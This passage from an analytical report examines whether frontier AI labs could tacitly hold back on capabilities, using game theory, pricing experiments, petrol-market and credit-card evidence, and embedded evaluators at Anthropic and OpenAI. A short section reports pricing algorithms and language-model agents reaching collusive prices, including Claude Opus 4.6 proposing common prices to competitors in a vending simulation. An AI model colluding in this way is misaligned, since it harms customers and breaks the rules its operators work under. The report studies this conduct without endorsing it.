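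Accounting for the harm from an accident changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. A lab therefore no longer gains by breaking a cap that the others keep. It would still race if the others were racing, because holding back alone would lose it the market and might not prevent the accident. Both restraint and racing are then stable, and a lab needs confidence that the others will hold back.

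*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how risky AI must be for a one-off race between two sides to become a stag hunt. Suppose winning is worth W, disaster costs X, and an AI built by either side causes disaster with probability p. If the other side holds back, building gains (1 − p)W and loses pX on average, so holding back is better once p exceeds W/(W + X). That threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large.

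Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when firms can adjust their speed at any time. In their model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and safety research advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), since the slower rival also does it less harm. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α. If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable. Above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer stable, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival did not.

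In the paper's example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off slowing down together. But if its rival always races, the leader earns slightly more by racing at once (0.345 per unit of its initial profit) than by slowing down until the rival catches up (0.340), which is enough to keep the race going.

The labs' leaders have described preferences that fit a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. These answers are not binding, and a lab that planned to race might say the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* still uses the older prisoner's dilemma comparison,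 because a lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk exists in both games, but only in a prisoner's dilemma would a lab want to race while everyone else held back.

Trust matters more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each think their rival may never stop, and that learn of a stop only after a delay. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes, even when both are rational and would prefer to stop together. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out this drawback, because there the opponent races anyway.

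### Who bears the harm

All this assumes that the lab takes the harm from an accident into account, but most of the harm from a serious one would fall on other people. A company can lose no more than it is worth. If its model helped someone start an epidemic, nearly all the victims would have no stake in the company, and courts might make it pay for only a small part of the damage.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a developer that cuts corners risks losing only its own winnings. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium until that risk reaches about 52 percent. Both kinds of play are stable between 52 and 92 percent. In the LessWrong post, a risk of only 10 percent is enough because the post counts disaster as nine times as bad as winning is good.

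Rivals may also bear part of the harm a lab causes. In Gan's three-lab model, each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The common rule is slower than a race but may still be too fast for the public, because it leaves out losses to anyone other than the labs. In the four-lab example, if the accident cost of 3 fell equally on all four, a lab considering defection would count only 0.75 of it and would need a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.4 to hold back.

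The reply is weakest for the worst accidents. A loss of control over AI that killed everyone would kill the labs' owners and staff too, so they would presumably give that harm full weight in their decisions if they thought it likely. Accident risk therefore supports restraint mainly among labs whose leaders take extreme risks seriously. It does much less to restrain a lab that expects ordinary accidents whose victims are outside the lab.

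### AI that speeds up AI research

A stronger model can help its developer build the next one, whereas a price cut does not make the next price cut any easier. A developer that defects by releasing a stronger model therefore gains a research tool as well as customers, which makes defection more attractive.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead multiplies the horizon by 1.8, a six-month lead by 3.2, and a one-year lead by about 10. The best public models now reach 27 hours, or more than three working days, so a lab six months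 behind would have a model with a horizon of about eight and a half hours, or roughly one working day.

These figures may overstate the practical value of a lead. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's horizons also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Real research is messier than a test with checkable answers, so tripling the time horizon may produce much less than three times as much useful work.

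There is more direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to internal data at Anthropic, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The company evidently thinks that its lead is worth protecting and that rivals could copy part of it.

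A lab's lead can grow if its better model speeds up its research. Suppose a lab is three months ahead and its model lets it do research 20 percent faster than its rivals. A year later it is more than five months ahead. In the four-lab example, this would raise q, the chance of keeping the lead, and make restraint harder to sustain. The lead would stop growing if the faster lab ran short of computing power or its rivals learned its methods.

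Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A lab that believed this would expect the race to end in about a year, so the threat of retaliation would do less to deter it from exceeding a tacit cap. But it might also think the danger is greatest at that point, which would give it a reason to hold back.

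A release cap would leave this incentive in place, because each lab would still use its strongest model for research. Delaying a training run may not help much either. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that delaying one run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. Both figures are medians from an uncertain model, but they suggest that a cap would have to restrict how labs use their models internally.

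### Developers outside the group

Even if the leading labs trusted one another, other developers would keep advancing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up. Epoch compares released models, and Mowshowitz points out that the leading labs have stronger ones internally, so other developers are further behind the true frontier than Epoch's estimates imply.

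The lag limits how long a cap can be profitable. If the leaders stop at a cap and the fringe, seven months behind, keeps up its pace, it will reach the cap in about seven months. Customers can then get an equally good model elsewhere, perhaps free, and soon a better one. The leaders can foresee this, which weakens their reasons to hold back from the start. Suppose the fringe could catch up at any time, after seven months on average, and the leaders would then earn nothing more. In the simple price model, four firms with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 could sustain restraint only if they responded to a defection within two months. If the fringe never caught up, they could take up to 2.7 years. If it caught up after three months on average, they would have to respond within one month.

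The leaders could instead raise the cap as fast as the fringe advances and keep a fixed lead. That would slow progress without giving up the market, but no statutory threshold could act as a focal point for a moving limit.

The fringe's speed depends partly on the leaders, because a developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and it is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of copying their models this way. Distillation does little to help a follower overtake the model it copies, so if the leaders stopped releasing stronger models, the fringe would probably slow down as it approached the cap.

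Computing power is a stronger reason to expect a longer lag. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can afford, and American export controls limit how many of the best ones Chinese developers can buy. The leaders would also keep adding chips while they held back. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, so halving the share spent on research extends the 18-month period to only 22 months. An entrant might decide not to spend billions of dollars to pass the cap, because the leaders could be ahead again within months. But the same reserve of chips would make any leader that broke the cap a greater threat to the others.

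Scarce computing power also protects a fixed level of capability only temporarily, because developers learn to do more with less. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match their capped capabilities in a little over two years, without distillation or more chips. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia could do it sooner because they already own or make the chips. A cap among the leading four or five labs would therefore last only if these three companies had their own reasons to stay behind.

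## Could a lab tell whether its rivals were holding back?

A lab that will hold back only while its rivals do needs a way to tell whether they are holding back. Petrol stations can see each other's displayed prices, but sellers in many other markets negotiate with each customer in private. Stigler argued that firms in such markets detect secret price cuts mainly by noticing that a rival is winning business it would not otherwise get.

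A discount also becomes harder to hide as more customers receive it. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one when 100 customers get it, and are almost certain to when 1,000 do. A lab that breaks a capability cap has the same difficulty if it sells the stronger model, because it has to tell customers that the model exists, but not if it uses the model only for its own research.

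Lost business is weak evidence, because every seller loses some customers by chance. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to a game of dice in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. With a fair die, the player would lose 20 or more about 8 percent of the time, so 20 losses prove little. Losing at the same rate over 1,000 rounds, or 400 times, would practically never happen by chance. A lab sees only a few major releases from each rival in a year, which is too few to rule out chance.

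### Breakdowns without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that must police one another when demand is uncertain. Ivaldi and colleagues give a simple version. Two firms charge the same high price, and each sees only its own sales. Occasionally demand disappears for one period and neither firm sells anything. A firm also sells nothing if its rival undercuts it, so a firm with no sales can't tell whether demand disappeared or its rival cheated.

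If the firms ignored periods without sales, each could undercut the other and blame weak demand. If they responded with a permanent price war, the first slump would end their cooperation. Instead, they can cut prices for a fixed number of periods after any period without sales, and then return to the high price. When this works, neither firm cheats, and each can infer that weak demand caused the slump. They still have to cut prices, because a firm that expected its rival to overlook a slump would cheat.

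Suppose demand fails in one period out of ten, and the firms have a discount factor of 0.9 per period. Two firms would need a price war of two periods after each slump, but four firms would need eight. The four would spend about 44 percent of their time in price wars, although none of them ever cheated. With n firms and a probability α of a slump in each period, even a permanent price war deters cheating only if

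δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − α).

For four firms, the right-hand side reaches 1 when α is 0.25, so if slumps are at least that common, the firms can't sustain the high price no matter how patient they are.

For AI developers, the ambiguous signal would be a surprisingly good model from a rival. Suppose the labs all keep to 10^26 operations while their methods improve at the rate Epoch AI estimated. After eight months, an honest lab could release a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^26 operations. Its rivals might reasonably suspect it of breaking the cap. If they don't respond, a lab that really does break the cap could use better methods as an excuse. If they respond by racing, the cap collapses even though everyone kept to it. Firms can raise their prices again after a price war, but the labs would have stronger models after a race and would have to restart the cap at a higher level.

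### The cost of finding out late

Delay makes restraint harder to sustain even when the evidence, once it arrives, is clear. Suppose a defection goes unseen for k periods, and the other firms start a price war as soon as they notice. In the simple price model, the defector takes the whole market's profit π for k periods and earns nothing afterwards, which is worth π(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Holding back is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

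δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The earlier condition for slow responses also applies when the delay comes from slow detection. Four firms need a discount factor of at least 0.75 if they detect a defection after one period, 0.87 after two and 0.93 after four. Detection may also depend on chance, as with leaks. If four firms have a one-in-four chance of detecting a defection in each period, they need a discount factor of at least 0.92, close to the 0.93 they need when detection is certain after four periods.

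Labs also need time to build a model that can compete with the defector's, so k has to include both the time to notice and the time to respond. With four firms, the limit in the earlier examples was about 1.4 years if the game had a 10 percent chance of ending each year, but only two months if outside developers were likely to catch up soon.

### What rivals can see

Labs see one another's public releases the day they come out and can pay for access to test them, as Anthropic did when it compared Fable 5 with other companies' models. Rivals could therefore easily catch a lab that broke a release cap by putting a stronger model on general sale. A sale to a few vetted customers or an intelligence agency would be harder to spot.

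Computing power is also difficult to hide. A large data centre needs permits and a grid connection, and satellites can photograph it during construction. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence to estimate how much capacity each developer has. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model, running small experiments or answering customers' questions. Estimates of the computing power used in a single training run usually come after the model's release and can be wrong by a factor of two or three. If the cap were 10^26 operations, rivals might notice a run of 10^27, but probably not one of 1.5 × 10^26.

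Labs can also learn about their rivals from researchers, who often move between the leading labs. California law makes these moves easier by voiding most non-compete clauses. Trade-secret law restricts what researchers may pass on, but a new employer may still learn that the old one was training a much bigger model. Stigler's arithmetic can be used to estimate the risk roughly. If 100 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of letting a rival find out, the chance of a leak is again 63 percent.

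Rumours can also be false. Stigler noted that buyers often invent low offers from other sellers to see how a firm will react. A lab that is raising money or hiring also has a reason to hint that its unreleased models are better than they are.

### What stays inside the lab

A developer may have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI published test results for its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything that strong in mathematics for several months. The gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 was about two months. Rivals knew about these models because the developers chose to announce them, which a lab secretly breaking a cap would not do.

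A case from Anthropic better illustrates the delay when a developer doesn't announce everything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. After working inside the company, METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. That delay is well within a limit of 1.4 years, but it exceeds a limit of two months before rivals have begun to respond.

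The public version of Anthropic's report, from August, would have worried a rival less than the private version would. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators.

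Better methods are harder for rivals to detect than bigger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. A rival with a perfect count of Anthropic's chips would therefore still have missed the acceleration.

Even evaluators working inside Anthropic could measure its rate of progress only roughly. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On one index of capability, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. If several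 labs were trying to keep to a common speed, errors this large would prevent them from telling a lab that was 30 percent too fast from one that was keeping to the limit, and a false alarm of the kind Green and Porter described would be quite likely. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, at least for someone with access to a lab's records.

### Letting evaluators in

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and finished models. Amodei called this access the key step for verifying any commitment to "pacing", the labs' word for deliberately slowing progress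 without halting it. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

METR's team had been at Anthropic for a month when Amodei made the commitment. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

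OpenAI has partly followed. On September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, and on November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

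Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. He thought it might satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies pledged in that accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but did not promise them employee-like access.

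Embedded evaluators could close one of the biggest gaps in what rivals can see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which misses risks from using it internally beforehand. Someone inside the lab could tell whether it was capping all its models or only the ones it released. But OpenAI's evaluators study whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them, not whether OpenAI is staying below a capability limit. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, since it measured the speed of progress.

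The terms also restrict what rivals could learn. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, the ones a suspicious rival would most want to know about. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. But METR could still publish its main conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions, and disclose how much evidence was missing. A cap would need little more than a trustworthy statement that a lab was above or below the line.

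Illegal price cartels have used intermediaries in a similar way. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, describe makers of plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and plastics that sent their sales figures to a trusted third party, which returned only totals. Members of a graphite cartel passed round a calculator, each secretly adding its own sales, so that they all saw only the total. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that too much information can make collusion harder, because it helps a firm choose the best moment to cheat. Their result applies to firms that have divided a market between them, but labs might have a similar problem. If a lab learned exactly how far behind its rivals were, it would know when it could exceed the cap and win. An evaluator that reported only whether each lab was under the cap would reveal much less.

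Rivals would also have to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its November findings are some evidence against this criticism, because they were less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public report. But Anthropic was cooperating at the time. A lab that wanted to break a cap could first reduce the evaluator's access, although its rivals might treat that as a warning.

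### Verification makes a cap less tacit

Labs can watch one another without an agreement if each voluntarily admits evaluators and reads what they publish about its rivals. But the reports could support a cap only if the evaluators measured the same thing in every lab and compared it with the same limit, and someone would have to choose that measure and limit. If the labs chose them together and each promised to submit to the checks, the cap would be more stable, but it would be an explicit agreement, which antitrust law may treat very differently from a tacit one. Amodei treats coordination between companies as a separate second step and expects parts of it to need government support.

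A government could provide the information without any agreement among the labs. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators, among other things. If such a law also made every frontier developer disclose the size of its largest training run soon after starting it, each lab could see whether the others were holding back.

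## How often do firms restrain themselves tacitly in experiments and markets?

AI developers might not hold back even if each could see the size of its rivals' training runs. Economists study this kind of situation in experiments where they pay people to run imaginary firms. The participants can see the results of each other's choices but can't communicate.

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran experimental markets in which two, three, four or five firms each chose how much to produce. Restraint meant producing less to keep the price high. Pairs showed some restraint. Groups of three tended to produce as much as they would have if each firm had considered only its own profit in that period. Groups of four or five never showed restraint and typically produced at least that much. Longer games don't seem to change this pattern. Over 1,200 periods, pairs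 slowly learned to collude, but no four-firm market became permanently collusive.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews other experiments and reports the same decline in collusion as the number of firms rises. Most participants in such experiments are students. In one experiment that also recruited managers, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among the managers.

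### Silence and talk

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, studied prices instead, in a market almost identical to the simple price model described earlier. The 168 student participants ran firms that could each supply all the customers at no cost. Customers would pay up to 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all of them. Each game lasted at least 20 periods, with a five-in-six chance of another period each time from then on. Treated as the discount factor, 5/6 is high enough for two, four or six firms to hold the price at 100, but not for eight.

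| Number of firms | Average price asked, without talking | Average selling price, without talking | Average selling price, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Four firms that could not talk to each other sold at a price of 6 out of a possible 100, even though they comfortably met the condition for stable collusion. In the larger markets, some firms kept posting high prices to signal to the others, but their rivals took the customers instead of following. This signalling is the main reason why eight firms that could not talk asked for 29 on average while the goods sold for about 1.

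Talking made a large difference. When the students could exchange typed messages for a minute before each period, the price rose in all 24 markets, even though their promises were not binding and defecting was as profitable as before. Groups of four gained the most from talking, because pairs already did fairly well without it and larger groups found it harder to keep their agreements. There are roughly four or five frontier labs, so they may have an unusually strong reason to make a tacit cap explicit.

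The effect of chat also persisted after it ended. In six four-firm markets, the experimenters allowed chat first and then switched it off. The average price afterwards was 67, compared with 6 in markets that had never had chat. The sample is small and the price drifted down over time, but this suggests that firms can maintain restraint without communicating even when they needed to communicate to establish it. They were much worse at restoring restraint after it broke down. Even with chat, a four-firm market whose price had fallen below 99 returned to 100 in the next period only 9 percent of the time.

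Public statements are a weak substitute for conversation. Fonseca and Normann note that in earlier experiments, one-sided price announcements typically lost their effect over time, while discussion among all the firms could keep prices high. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that the company would slow down if others did is closer to making an announcement than to having a discussion.

### When cooperation is possible but doesn't happen

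Even two players often fail to cooperate when the stability condition is met. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Most of these games were repeated, with a known chance of another round each time. In the first round of their seventh game, 49 percent of people cooperated when cooperation could in theory be stable, compared with 14 percent when it could not.

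The stability condition assumes that a player who holds back is sure the other will too. Real players aren't sure, so they also consider what they would lose by being the only one to cooperate. Let g be the extra profit from defecting and ℓ the loss from holding back alone, each divided by the amount by which joint restraint beats open competition. The usual condition is δ ≥ g/(1 + g). A stricter one asks whether holding back is still the better choice when the other player is as likely to defect from the start as to cooperate until someone defects:

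δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In the earlier example, a lab earned $10 billion a year under a cap, $18 billion in the year it broke the cap alone, and $6 billion a year in a race. Breaking the cap alone adds $8 billion that year, and a lab earns $4 billion a year more under the cap than in a race, so g is 8/4 = 2 and the usual threshold is 0.67. Now suppose there are only two labs, and a lab that keeps to the cap while its rival breaks it earns $2 billion that year. Then ℓ is 4/4 = 1, and the stricter threshold is 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.7, the cap could be stable, but a lab would keep to it only if it were at least 75 percent sure that its rival would too. With a discount factor of 0.8, it would need to be only 33 percent sure.

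The stricter condition predicts behaviour better, though still not very well. In the seventh game, 56 percent of people cooperated when it held and 16 percent when it didn't. Cooperation was high only when the parameters strongly favoured it. In one such experiment, with a discount factor of 0.875 and low values of g and ℓ, 86 percent cooperated. Almost nobody cooperated when a player who did so alone would lose eight times what joint cooperation was worth.

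People also needed practice before the prospect of future rounds had a large effect on cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in someone's first game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. Labs have no practice games, so the results for beginners may be the better guide to their behavior. People were also 12 points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had begun by cooperating.

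Progress is harder to restrain than price, so a game about a race would be a closer test of a capability cap. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who fell behind were more inclined to cut corners on safety. That is a bad sign for a cap among unequal labs, since the weakest would start behind.

### How petrol stations in Perth learned to coordinate

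Experimenters record every failed attempt at tacit restraint, but field studies miss cases such as a seller that raises its price, finds no followers and cuts it again the next morning. Data on illegal cartels have a similar gap, as Fonseca and Normann point out, because they cover only the cartels that formed, got caught and went to court. Firms that can collude tacitly have less reason to form a cartel. Field studies can therefore show how tacit restraint arises, but not how often attempts at it succeed.

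The most detailed account is *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019), which uses every petrol station's daily price in Perth, Australia, over about 14 years. BP, Caltex and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths ran about two-thirds of the stations. A state programme made it very easy for these companies to watch one another's prices. Each station had to submit its next day's price by 2 pm and keep to it for 24 hours, and a public website listed all the prices.

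Perth's petrol prices had long moved in cycles. They jumped by about 11 cents a litre, fell a little each day until they approached cost, and then jumped again, but the timing of the jumps varied. In April 2009, BP began raising its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved its increases to Fridays and the others followed. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, although this left its prices 10 to 15 percent above its rivals' for two days a week. In December it switched to Fridays too, and the cycle became unstable.

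BP tried again in March 2010. One week it skipped its Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised theirs on Thursday. From then on, BP raised prices at a few stations each Wednesday, which showed everyone the new price. In at least 90 percent of weeks, each rival's typical price on Thursday matched it exactly. All four companies then mostly cut their prices by two cents a day until the next Thursday.

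About ten weeks later, BP left out the Wednesday signal, apparently to test whether the others still needed it. Coles and Woolworths did not raise their prices that Thursday, so BP resumed its signals. It ran five more tests, and in August 2012 it stopped leading altogether. By then the companies could all raise their prices on the same day without a signal. The average margin rose from 4.9 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10 cents afterwards. Part of that rise was a national trend. Compared with other Australian cities, the margin rose by between 1 and 3.5 cents, depending on the method.

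Byrne and de Roos can't rule out secret phone calls, but the rivals began to coordinate slowly and unevenly, which looks more like learning than a deal. If so, four large firms can coordinate without communicating, which the experiments gave little reason to expect. BP's size seems to have helped. As the largest firm, it was able to lead, and the others paid attention to it, although the simplest theory predicts that unequal firms find restraint harder.

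The stations also chose simple rules, a day of the week and a round number of cents, even though they could see every price in the city. Simple rules are easy to convey without words, and a breach is easy to recognise. *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations* similarly reports that petrol prices in the United States are higher and change less often where stations commonly use certain odd-numbered prices. A legal threshold such as 10^26 operations has the same advantages over a vague understanding that everyone should slow down.

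But Perth's companies needed about 170 weekly price cycles, over more than three years, to reach this point. A lab with four major releases a year would take over 40 years to make as many moves. BP also lost little when nobody followed its price increases. It gave up some sales for two days and could then cut its prices again. A lab that tried to lead by holding back might lose customers and months of research that it could not easily recover.

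### Legal limits as focal points

In the 1980s, most American credit card issuers faced a state ceiling on the interest they could charge, and well over half charged exactly the ceiling. This could happen with or without tacit collusion. An 18 percent ceiling forces every bank down to 18 if competition would have led to a rate of 20 percent. But if competition would have led to 15 percent, banks that all charge 18 are holding back from competing, and they can use the ceiling as a common price without ever discussing it.

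In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) built a statistical model to separate the two cases and concluded that tacit collusion at ceilings above the competitive rate was prevalent in the early 1980s. In an earlier version of the paper, Knittel and Stango (2001) report that collusion was more likely in states where a few banks dominated, and less likely when the ceiling was higher or demand was strong. The result for demand fits Rotemberg and Saloner's theory that booms increase the temptation to defect. More banks also entered the card business where there were signs of collusion, and by the end of the decade national competition had weakened collusion.

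Laboratory experiments have failed to reproduce the effect. *Price ceilings as focal points* (2009) tested whether a price ceiling would lead firms to collude by charging that price, and found that it did not. Engelmann and Müller suspected that collusion of any kind had been too difficult in such markets, so in *Collusion through price ceilings* they designed one to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible. Collusion was still as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and prices were fairly close to what firms would charge if they considered only the current period.

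Other field evidence is consistent with Knittel and Stango. *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices* examined the repeal of a rule that had capped markups on all but five kinds of fresh fruit and vegetables. After the repeal, wholesale and retail prices fell relative to those of the five exempt products. If competition had already kept markups below the caps, sellers would have had no reason to cut prices when the caps ended. A comparison of eight Canadian cities, reported in Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, found that petrol prices were higher where provinces had set ceilings, though the researchers lacked the company data to confirm collusion.

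The field and laboratory results may both be right. Banks and wholesalers had dealt with the same rivals for years, and some may already have been close to colluding when the law gave them an obvious price to settle on. The players in the experiments were strangers, and seeing a number on a screen didn't make them trust one another. On this reading, a legal threshold helps a group settle where to hold back, but doesn't make it willing to do so. The field results could also have other causes that no statistical model can fully rule out, whereas the experimenters controlled the conditions in which the players made their choices.

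A compute threshold also differs from a price ceiling in how the law treats a defector. A bank defected by charging less than the ceiling, which the law did nothing to discourage, but a lab that crosses the threshold takes on new duties. Labs should therefore have more reason to stop at the threshold than banks had to stay at the ceiling.

Firms sometimes hold back because legislators threaten a new law. In November 1991, members of Congress threatened to cap credit card rates. In *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, Stango (2002) found that rates then fell, most of all at the larger and more visible issuers. When an issuer announced a cut, its share price and those of its rivals rose by an unusual amount. Similar cuts at other times had no such effect. Investors apparently thought that one issuer's restraint benefited the whole industry by making the threatened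 law less likely.

### Restraint that nobody planned

Pricing software can learn restraint without anyone intending it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. Two competing programs learned to earn about 85 percent of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought, and the share was still 56 percent with four programs, far more than four students who could not talk to each other achieved. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, a punishment no one had programmed, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

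There are signs of tacit restraint in real markets too. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations had adopted the software.

Language models reach prices above the competitive level faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, first circulated in 2024 and later revised), agents built on such models quickly settled on these prices, although their instructions never mentioned collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected the prices. Agents have also tried to collude explicitly. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated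 vending machine business, had written to its competitors to propose common prices.

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods on average to settle into their high prices. They could experiment that much because a bad price cost them one period's profit and they could try again in the next. No lab can experiment with training runs that way.

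## Have competitors capped their products' performance before?

The petrol companies in Perth and the American credit card issuers avoided competing on price. In a few industries, competitors have also limited what their products could do, which is closer to a capability cap. The five closest precedents involve cars, motorcycles and light bulbs. The evidence ranges from stories in the motoring press to an official decision in which the companies admitted taking part.

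### Horsepower and top speed

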